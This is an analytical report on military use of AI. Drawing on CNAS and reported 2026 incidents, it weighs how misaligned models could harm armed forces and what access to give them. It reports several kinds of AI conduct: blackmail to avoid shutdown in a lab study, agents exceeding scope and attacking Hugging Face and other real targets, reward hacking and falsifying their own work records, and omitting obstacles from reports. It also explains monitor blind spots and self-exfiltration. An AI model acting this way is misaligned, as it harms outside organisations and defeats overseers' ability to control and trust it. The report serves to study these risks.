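Testing in combat is reasonable for cheap drones. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. If a tenth of them carried the same new guidance software, they would make 12,600 flights in two weeks. If none failed, that would suggest a failure rate below about 1 in 4,000. If the software failed on 1% of flights, there would be about nine failures a day, and units could switch back to the old version. These trials would also test the current version of the software under real jamming and against a real enemy, conditions that a test range can't fully reproduce.

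Field testing is a sound substitute for proof before use when a failure does little harm, when people notice it quickly and can trace it to the system, and when they can stop using the system before the damage spreads. A drone that loses its target and crashes in a field meets these conditions, but one that destroys the wrong vehicle may not, because its video ends on impact and there may be nobody to check who was inside.

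The harm from discovering a system's failures in use grows quickly as its role becomes more consequential. If a force acted on 100 unreviewed recommendations to learn that its targeting software was wrong 10% of the time, it would make about ten wrongful strikes. It could learn the same thing from 100 archived cases without hurting anyone. A single missile-warning failure could start a nuclear war, so waiting for failures in use is unacceptable.

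Steckler similarly argues that Ukraine's approach suits cheap drones with human pilots, but that forces tolerate less unreliability from fully autonomous systems. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even as autonomous technology became more available. Its rapid approvals are therefore weak evidence that armed forces could safely approve autonomous systems in two weeks. They are even weaker evidence for software agents, whose failures can be hard to see. An agent that secretly kept passwords it found while working might cause no visible harm for months, and its operators would count that time as successful use.

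## Why greater capability does not cure misalignment

An AI agent that secretly keeps passwords may be very good at its assigned work. Greater skill would not make it stop, and might make the passwords harder to find. CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability because greater capability can make misalignment worse, tests can miss it, and its errors are more likely to compound.

### A wrong goal compared with poor performance

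Suppose an army wants software that finds missile launchers, but in training the software learned to detect any long vehicle under camouflage netting. An area contains 80 launchers and 20 fuel tankers that fit this description. A version that detects half of these vehicles marks 40 launchers and 10 tankers. An improved version that detects every one marks all 80 launchers and all 20 tankers. The upgrade does more harm than good if the harm from attacking a tanker is more than four times the benefit of destroying a launcher. If the software had confused tankers with launchers because its images were blurred, sharper images would have reduced the mistakes.

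CNAS is right to say only that improving a misaligned system "might worsen outcomes". A system with a partly wrong goal still does much of what its operators want, so improving it could be worthwhile if its mistakes do little harm.

Software that identifies every long vehicle under netting as a launcher would get a perfect score on a test range where all such vehicles are launchers. The error might first appear when the software encounters a fuel convoy in a war.

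Compounding is easiest to see in logistics. Suppose a planning system gets each delivery to a depot wrong by one tonne. If deliveries are over or under at random, the errors mostly cancel out, and after 100 deliveries the depot's total is typically off by about √100, or 10 tonnes. If the system has learned a goal that favours other depots, every delivery is one tonne short, and after 100 deliveries the depot is missing 100 tonnes. After 10,000 deliveries, the total is typically off by about 100 tonnes if the errors are random, but by 10,000 tonnes if the system favours other depots.

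Errors can also build up steadily in a system with no learned goal, as they did in the Patriot's clock at Dhahran. According to CNAS, the more distinctive danger is that a misaligned system may counteract attempts to correct it. An auditor who added up the deliveries would notice 10,000 missing tonnes, but the planning system could hide the shortfall if it also wrote the delivery records.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

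Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers tried to train a robotic arm to grasp an object by reinforcing movements approved by people watching through a camera. The arm learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluators approved this movement, so training reinforced it even though the arm was not grasping the object.

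A simplified calculation shows why training by reward encourages this. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes an automatic check 20% of the time, while a trick that fools the check passes 90% of the time. At first, the model tries the trick in 1% of attempts. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it earns the reward, the odds of the trick rise 4.5-fold per round (0.9/0.2). The trick makes up 48% of attempts after three rounds and 95% after five.

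Developers can withhold the reward when they notice the trick. If they catch a share c of the tricks, cheating still pays better than honest work as long as

0.9 × (1 − c) > 0.2

The checks therefore have to catch at least 78% of tricks. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, they have to catch 98%. On an impossible task, honest work receives no reward, so any trick that sometimes goes unnoticed receives more. Training also favours the tricks that the checks miss, which is why CNAS says training gives models an incentive to avoid detection.

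This matters more now because reinforcement learning has contributed a growing share of progress since late 2024. Before then, models gained most of their capability by learning to predict the next word, which did not directly reward them for completing tasks.

Learning to cheat in one setting can also make a model misbehave in others. CNAS cites 2025 Anthropic research in which models that learned to hack rewards became more prone to deception and sabotage elsewhere. Standard safety training made them appear aligned on prompts similar to the training prompts, but they remained misaligned on other tasks. If developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, it does not learn to treat cheating as breaking the rules, and the wider misbehaviour does not follow. Developers still have to address the cheating itself separately.

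Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. CNAS's example is an agent that researchers trained to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same movements and earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. More practice on the original levels would only have made it faster at going right.

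The researchers could have prevented this by moving the coin around during training, but only if they had anticipated that difference. Such differences may be much harder to anticipate in a military system. CNAS worries about systems that learn to succeed tactically without regard for escalation. Suppose a planner trains on wargames in which destroying an enemy's radar always helps and never alarms anyone. It may recommend the same attack when the radar is part of the enemy's nuclear warning system.

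Neither the robotic arm nor the coin-seeking agent had any concept of deceiving people. A frontier model has learned from a great deal of human writing about goals, strategy and deception, so it could in principle recognise that its goal differs from its operators' and hide the difference.

### When deception and force are part of the job

Developers have largely tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Armed forces need models that can depart from all three. A model may have to withhold information from an officer without the right clearance, mislead an enemy about where a brigade is going, or help plan an attack. It must do these things only when authorized. For example, a model that writes false radio messages to deceive the enemy should still give its own commander accurate fuel reports.

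Authorising a model to deceive in some tasks makes it much harder for the model to learn when deception is forbidden. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 tasks call for authorised deception, and the model judges correctly 99.9% of the time whether it has permission. It will deceive the enemy as ordered about 100 times and deceive someone without permission about ten times. Testers of a civilian product can count nearly every lie as a failure, because deception is almost never part of the task. Military testers have to know who gave the order to deceive, whom it covered and whether it was still in force, and an enemy may try to forge such an order.

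Intelligence services impose similar rules on their staff and have procedures for catching those who break them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models will pose the same insider risks as human staff, but that existing policies and detection programmes have not adapted to them. The comparison is useful because insiders do harm with access that their organisation deliberately gave them.

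War may also make misalignment more likely to show, because it produces unfamiliar situations and an enemy will try to create more of them. CNAS adds that stories in models' training data about military AI turning on its operators might influence how the models behave. That is speculative, since researchers have done little work on whether a military setting changes a model's behavior.

### Evidence from the laboratory

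The best-known laboratory evidence is a June 2025 study in which Anthropic put leading models in simulated companies where they could read employees' emails and send their own. In one scenario, a model learned that the company planned to shut it down and that an executive was having an affair. Models from several developers regularly blackmailed the executive.

Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that so many salient cues were unlikely to appear together in a real deployment. The Council on Foreign Relations article criticises some tests of military generative AI for similar reasons. CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits what developers can promise about less contrived ones.

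Both sides have a point, because the chance of harm per use is

chance that the situation arises × chance that the model misbehaves in it

The study measured how often models resort to blackmail in a particular situation, but not how often that situation arises. A model that resorts to blackmail half the time, in a situation that arises once in 10 million uses, does so once in 20 million uses. The study therefore shows that models can choose such conduct but provides little evidence of how often they will. Rarity in peacetime is also less reassuring when an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that lead to it.

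Models can also cheat without an elaborate scenario. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke or sidestepped the rules in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In a July commentary, CNAS (2026) cited a METR finding that cheating accounted for at least one in six of frontier models' successes on METR's hardest tasks.

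AISI's figures show that cheating is common, but not that it becomes more common as models improve. OpenAI's successive models had cheating rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%, with no clear trend, and Mythos Preview cheated least despite being among the more capable models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack is stronger evidence than a contrived scenario because it happened on real systems and outside researchers investigated it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' conduct.

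OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Faults in the test made some of the tasks impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One became a coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others, who often delegated parts of it. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found agents joining in even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

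METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any answer obtained improperly. So they researched how to falsify those records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented this check of the records, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had, without attacking anyone.

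This resembles reward hacking on an impossible task, where only cheating earns the reward. The agents' misaligned actions also compounded, so the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Less capable agents with the same aim would probably have failed to organise themselves, let alone break into another company's systems.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those launched, and the others may have behaved better or may never have found the messages.

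OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. An armed force would have to relax some of those guardrails to use a model for hacking at all, so this offers it less reassurance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that other agents misbehaved too, cheating on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

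### Other incidents on real systems

AISI documented 19 attempts to compromise real people and organisations during tests in July, in which models had open internet access and some safety filters were switched off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 17 of the attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol made two. The agents created fake identities and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The researchers traced all 19 attempts to "a few connected behaviors", so they were not 19 independent failures.

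OpenAI says the task instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI had deliberately let the agents use the internet, and the software developer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that they attacked real targets under those conditions. Tighter containment would probably have prevented the harm, which is an argument for better control, but the agents still went beyond the simulated networks that AISI meant them to attack. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed this to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective. Such persistence is valuable in a military agent as long as the objective doesn't require anything its commander would forbid.

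Two other cases affected organisations outside any test. Later in July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. None of these incidents involved a military system. Most happened during tests, and public reports do not include the total number of agent tasks needed to calculate an incident rate.

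### AISI's comparison of three models

To find out whether conduct is getting better or worse, testers have to put successive models in the same situation. AISI put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and two earlier models through a difficult hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. AISI recorded whether each model carried out a complete supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on a target outside the exercise.

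GPT-6 Astra carried out supply chain attacks despite being told not to in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The whole environment was simulated, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such behaviour.

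Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither earlier model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, so asking for permission did not ensure that a human had approved the attack.

Clearer instructions helped a great deal in an earlier set of runs described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra showed out-of-scope behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Despite this thirtyfold reduction, two failures in 500 runs show only that the rate is below about 1 in 80, at 95% confidence. Military orders also cannot list everything an agent must not do.

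AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often considered whether its environment was fake and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is fake, the result is much less alarming. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope, so a model's belief that its environment is fake is a poor safeguard.

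The comparison also mixes willingness with skill, because only completed attacks count. If Astra and Sol had both attempted the attack in 40% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would be almost exactly 29% and 6%. A skill gap that large is plausible. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that success on the firm's easy real-world hacking challenges rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, which suggests that willingness increased too.

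### Evidence that newer models behave better

OpenAI concludes from its own tests that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In another test in the system card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured how often the models falsified data in a simulated research task. Lower figures are better in every row below.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
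| Attacked a planted target outside a hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in realistic office work, with rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Drew a severe misalignment flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The coding result is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had both models continue them in a simulated workspace. Its monitoring system flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. OpenAI calls the overall prevalence very low, but Astra's rate is about 1 in 1,600. If each flag marked a real unauthorised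 action, that would be about six times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in this report's first invented example.

The count also depends on what the monitor can detect. The monitor relies on the reasoning a model writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe acts but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have behaved equally badly. A gap that wide seems unlikely for the most destructive acts, which OpenAI says are usually apparent from the actions alone, but it is harder to rule out for subtler ones.

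Apollo thinks its low figure for Astra is not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days to test the model, which often said it suspected it was being tested. In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critic goes further, suggesting that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign. That could be true, but by that reasoning neither good nor bad results would count in a model's favour.

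The last row does not necessarily contradict the others. Astra may have learned to respect barriers in office tasks and avoid planted traps in tests, yet still overreach when it faces a hard hacking task, a record of failure and an open connection all at once. OpenAI itself warns that finding no attacks on two planted targets is weak evidence about other tasks. When choosing a model, a logistics staff should give more weight to the office results, while a cyber command should give more weight to AISI's results.

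Alignment has not improved steadily. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A commander who relies on such reports could learn about the obstacles too late.

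### Why a lower rate can mean more harm

Even if the rate of misbehaviour really has halved, the total harm can rise. If a force gives its agents N tasks, each with a probability p of a misaligned act that does harm L on average, then

expected harm = N × p × L

Suppose an older agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, oversteps once in 1,000 tasks and causes $10,000 of damage each time, for an expected harm of $10,000 a day. Its successor oversteps half as often, so the force gives it ten times as many tasks. It is also more capable and has wider access, so each misaligned act does three times the damage. The force can now expect five such acts a day at $30,000 each, or $150,000 a day, which is fifteen times the earlier expected harm. To keep expected harm at $10,000 a day, the successor's rate would have to be one-thirtieth of the older agent's.

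The tenfold and threefold increases are invented, but both terms tend to grow with capability. People give more work to systems that do it well, as the roughly fivefold growth in Maven's users shows. More capable agents can also do more damage when they overstep. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, so this does not show that Astra could defeat an alert security team. But if an agent as capable as Astra went beyond its orders, it could reach systems that would have kept Sol out.

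The newer agent can still be worth using despite the greater total harm, because the gains also grow with the number of tasks. The expected harm per task has risen only from $10 to $15, so if the new agent is worth at least $5 more per task, the force still comes out ahead. This break-even calculation works well for damage that a force can repair or pay for.

When a failure can't be undone, the chance that it ever happens matters more than the average outcome. Suppose an older agent has a one in a million chance of causing such a failure on each task and handles 100,000 tasks a year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10%. If a newer agent has half that chance per task but handles a million tasks a year, the yearly chance rises to 39%. To keep it at 10%, the newer agent would have to be ten times as safe per task as the older one.

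## How much access and authority to give a capable system

Operators who can't make an agent ten times safer can still limit the harm it does by restricting its access (the data and systems it can reach) and its authority (the actions it may take without asking). According to CNAS, organisations generally restrict both. They let intelligence systems see only some of the data, don't let planning systems carry out decisions, and keep cyber systems in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to real networks. As models improve, each of these restrictions prevents more useful work.

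### When wider access is worth the risk

We can use the break-even formula to test whether this makes alignment the binding constraint. G is now the extra gain on each task from wider access, and L is the extra loss each time the system misuses that access, both in arbitrary units.

| Model | Gain per task | Loss per failure | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
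| Better model, same possible loss | 90 | 10,000 | 0.009 |
| Better model, larger possible loss | 90 | 10 million | 0.000009 |

Suppose that all three models misuse their access on 1 task in 1,000. The early model's rate is ten times its limit for wider access. If the possible loss has stayed the same, the better model is well within its limit, and its operators should grant the access and accept the failures. They should refuse only if the possible loss has passed 90,000.

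CNAS emphasises the growing gain, but the tolerable failure rate falls only if losses grow faster than gains. The growing gain still explains why people would start to notice the constraint. A guarantee that the early model would never misuse wider access is worth only 1 per task, so nobody would give up much to get it. For the better model, the same guarantee is worth 90 per task if the possible loss is 10 million, because wider access would not be granted without it.

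### Data, command systems and the open internet

The case for giving a model wider access in intelligence analysis is that it can combine more sources. A model with 10 datasets can compare 45 pairs of them, and one with 40 can compare 780, about 17 times as many. Wider access also gives the model more ways to reveal secrets by combining sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a manager at the software company Broadcom imagines a model with maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it could produce a list of the force's weak points that none of its sources contained. The example is hypothetical and his company sells security products, but it shows why permission to read each source separately is not enough when a model can combine them.

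A model that can only read and write text has few ways to misuse what it learns. Inappropriate whistleblowing, for instance, which worries CNAS, is hard without an outside email account. But people may act on what the model writes. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and the military had already begun planning to act on it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, Hindustan Times' summary of their reporting for CNN, adds that the plan was for armed personnel to board the ship, and that aircraft were in the air.

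A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The accounts rely on anonymous sources and give no sign that the chatbot was pursuing a goal of its own, so this looks like ordinary error. Still, the chatbot had no authority to act, and its mistake nearly caused a confrontation between nuclear powers. Restricting what a system may do therefore keeps L small only if people also check what it tells them.

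Planning systems need links to command systems, and it helps to weigh the benefit and risk of each link separately. Suppose a link that lets a planner read unit positions and fuel levels adds $3,000 of value per plan and raises the loss from a failure by $1 million. Its break-even failure rate is 3 in 1,000. Permission to issue the resulting orders adds another $1,000 per plan by saving an officer's time, but raises the loss from a failure by another $18 million, so its break-even rate is 1 in 18,000. A planner that fails once in 1,000 plans should get the first link but not the second. A headquarters that assessed the two links only as a package would find a break-even rate of 1 in 4,750 and refuse both.

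These figures would change if saving time were worth much more, as it is for a warship with seconds to shoot down a missile. For most planning, though, a commander can get much of the benefit without letting the system issue orders.

Cyber operations are harder to divide up in this way. A model can practise on a copy of an enemy's network in a sandbox, but it needs an open connection to reach the real one. That connection also lets it reach hospitals, allies and companies that have nothing to do with its task, as OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. If the agent belongs to an armed force, the government whose network it enters may take the intrusion for a deliberate act. Of CNAS's three cases, cyber operations are therefore the one where losses could most plausibly grow faster than gains.

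### Failures that may be irreversible

CNAS singles out cyber operations and AI research because misalignment in these areas may be difficult or impossible to reverse. With most agents, the harm from a failure is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the number of days before someone stops the agent. An agent that does $50,000 of damage a day and runs for two days costs $100,000. If nobody can stop it, it costs about $18 million after a year, and the total keeps rising.

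If a model copied itself to outside computers, which is called self-exfiltration, its operators might no longer be able to stop it. CNAS says the danger depends on the model's hacking skill, its internet connection, how well it is isolated from systems it could use to copy itself, and whether the defences match its abilities. National security agencies may face the problem first because they are the most likely to deploy models with advanced offensive skills.

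Some precautions interfere little with an agent's work. Suppose a model's files take up 1 terabyte. Copying them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If operators cap outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, copying takes three months, and the agent can still send about 20,000 words of text every second. But the cap doesn't stop an agent from sending out stolen passwords, which fit in a single message.

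Using AI models in AI research is dangerous because the models they help build can inherit their faults. Models now produce training data, write training code, shape the rewards for other models and help evaluate their successors, which CNAS compares to trusted insider access. A misaligned model in that position could pass on its tendencies or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In the Anthropic experiment with hidden triggers, the planted behaviour survived safety training, including training designed to provoke it.

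CNAS warns that one such failure could propagate indefinitely. Whether it does depends on how often developers catch it. If they find and remove an inherited fault with probability r in each generation, the chance that it survives n generations is (1 − r)ⁿ. A fault has a 3% chance of surviving five generations if r is 50%, and a 59% chance if r is 10%. A model that helps to evaluate its successors could lower r by overlooking the fault it passed on.

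When an armed force buys a model, the developer decides what earlier models may do during its training, and the buyer has little say. CNAS recommends cryptographic methods that would let developers prove how they trained a model. It also advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that they can use one model to check another.

### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

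The clearest cases in which doubt about a model's conduct has limited its use are civilian decisions, most of them by OpenAI. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

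OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company said it was pausing other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Models act on other systems through tools, so this was a restriction on authority of the kind CNAS describes. It also risked putting the company behind in a close race with its competitors.

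The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra best fits the definition of a binding constraint. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, so it presumably thought the model was capable enough to sell. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If that account is right, better conduct alone would have allowed the release. OpenAI next released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Because GPT-6.2 Astra was a different model from the one shelved, the sequence is not quite a natural experiment.

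The limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions are weaker evidence that developers doubt a model's own aims. OpenAI restricted the full functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These limits depend on who the user is, which suggests that OpenAI mainly feared criminals and hostile states. Restricting access to trustworthy users would not resolve a doubt about the model's own aims. The same reasoning applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of cybersecurity risks and possible misuse, while the US National Security Agency reportedly received access, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*.

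### What the Pentagon lets agents do

The Pentagon widened access during the same months. In March 2026 it began giving its three million staff Google's Gemini agents on unclassified networks. According to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said classified and top secret networks would follow. He said the Pentagon was starting with unclassified networks because most of the users were there, and did not cite safety.

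Pentagon staff can build their own agents without writing code. In less than five weeks they made more than 103,000 agents and ran them 1.1 million times, an average of about 11 times each, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can perform multi-step tasks and draw on several data sources, and their makers can share them with a team for immediate use. Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and estimates of what an operation will require. A person should then review these drafts.

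GenAI.mil, the platform that hosts them, added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the ChatGPT version had gone through months of security testing. Both are cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The platform had over 1.7 million users after nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

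Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, is much closer to combat. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not select or strike targets on its own. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) says the project runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Both descriptions can be accurate if the agents only advise at every stage.

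Frontier models also work with classified data. In the Iran war, the military used Claude and Maven to sift live classified data from satellites and other surveillance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The Pentagon has since made agreements with other companies (eight by IBTimes India's count, seven by the Washington Examiner's) to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic is not among them. The restriction on data for intelligence analysis has therefore loosened considerably, and public evidence about the models' alignment did not prompt the change. A pilot programme announced in October may go further by using AI to manage the classification and handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

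The rules for software are stricter. A Pentagon instruction in force since September 8 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. Developers must also record which models they used and may not put non-public code into unapproved AI services, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

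### No military counterpart so far

No armed force or intelligence agency appears to have publicly restricted, delayed or withdrawn a frontier model because it doubted the model's alignment. The software instruction comes closest, since it would limit the damage from a misaligned coding agent. But it would apply equally to an aligned model that makes mistakes, and Harper doesn't report that it was prompted by a finding about any model's aims.

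The order to stop using Anthropic's tools is a weaker match than it looks, because the dispute was about what the government could use Claude for. The government did not claim to have caught Claude pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the White House told federal agencies to phase out its products, though a judge temporarily blocked the ban in March, The Record reports.

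Officials may have made such decisions in secret, or other limits may already keep models out of the roles where alignment would matter most. On October 27 Michael ordered a study of the obstacles to using commercial AI on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists facilities, security approvals, vendors' access to data and procurement rules among the study's subjects. If a commercial agent still lacks security approvals, even perfect evidence of its alignment would not get it onto the network, so alignment would be an unmet requirement but not the binding constraint.

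Military leaders also have strong reasons not to hold back on AI. After the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States must not lose the AI race, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, which cites Politico.

### What safeguards cost

Safeguards let operators widen access without first determining a model's aims. Limiting permissions is often the safeguard that reduces usefulness least. An agent that a Pentagon team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. If its operators denied it one sensitive database and staff needed ten hours to do that part by hand, the agent would still save 75 hours instead of 85. A restriction reduces usefulness much more when the task depends on the forbidden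 system, as cyber operations depend on the internet.

Human approval takes time, so it matters which actions need it. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps on a task, and five of them change something outside its own workspace. At two minutes each, approving every step takes almost seven hours, while approving only those five takes ten minutes. The Pentagon's special rule for critical code follows the same logic. This approach works only if someone has correctly identified the dangerous steps in advance.

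Logging what an agent does barely slows it down, but reading the logs takes many hours of staff time. Pentagon staff were running about 180,000 agent sessions a week in April, according to Breaking Defense. At five minutes per session, checking them all would take 375 people working full time. Checking a random 1% would take about four people, but if one session in 10,000 involved serious misconduct, they would find a case only about every six weeks. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Defense One, 2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official described tracking every agent's performance as a major challenge, and adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. Operators also have to keep the logs where the agents can't edit them, because OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify their own records.

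CNAS recommends testing such safeguards by assuming the model is hostile. A red team gets the access a misaligned model would have, such as email and code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm without detection. Because people play the model's part, it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test. But if the red team fails to break out, that is only weak evidence that the safeguards would contain a model that hacks better than the team.

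An agent is easy to shut down while it is new and the staff still know how to do its work. Shutting it down becomes harder as it proves useful. If the 101st Airborne switched off its cyber agent, it would need another 85 hours of work each time it ran the task, from people it may since have reassigned.

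## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A headquarters that depends on an agent has a reason to keep it running even when it falls short of a safety requirement, and it can do so by getting the requirement relaxed. Suppose a model does its work well but takes an unauthorised action once in 1,000 tasks, in a role that allows only one in 10,000. Engineers might need years to cut that rate to one in 10,000, but a senior official could raise the limit to one in 500 in an afternoon. Either change would remove the constraint, but at 10,000 tasks a day, raising the limit would leave the force with about ten unauthorised actions a day instead of one.

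In 2026 the US defence secretary, an AI developer, two courts and the Senate all had a say in where such limits should lie.

### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed the Department of War's (2026) *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders and commanders. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

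He doesn't define "alignment". Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" for policies that agree, so he could conceivably have meant offices that still disagree. The aims of AI models seem a more natural reading in a passage about deploying AI. If he meant those, he was accepting as general policy the risk that CNAS expects to hold back adoption.

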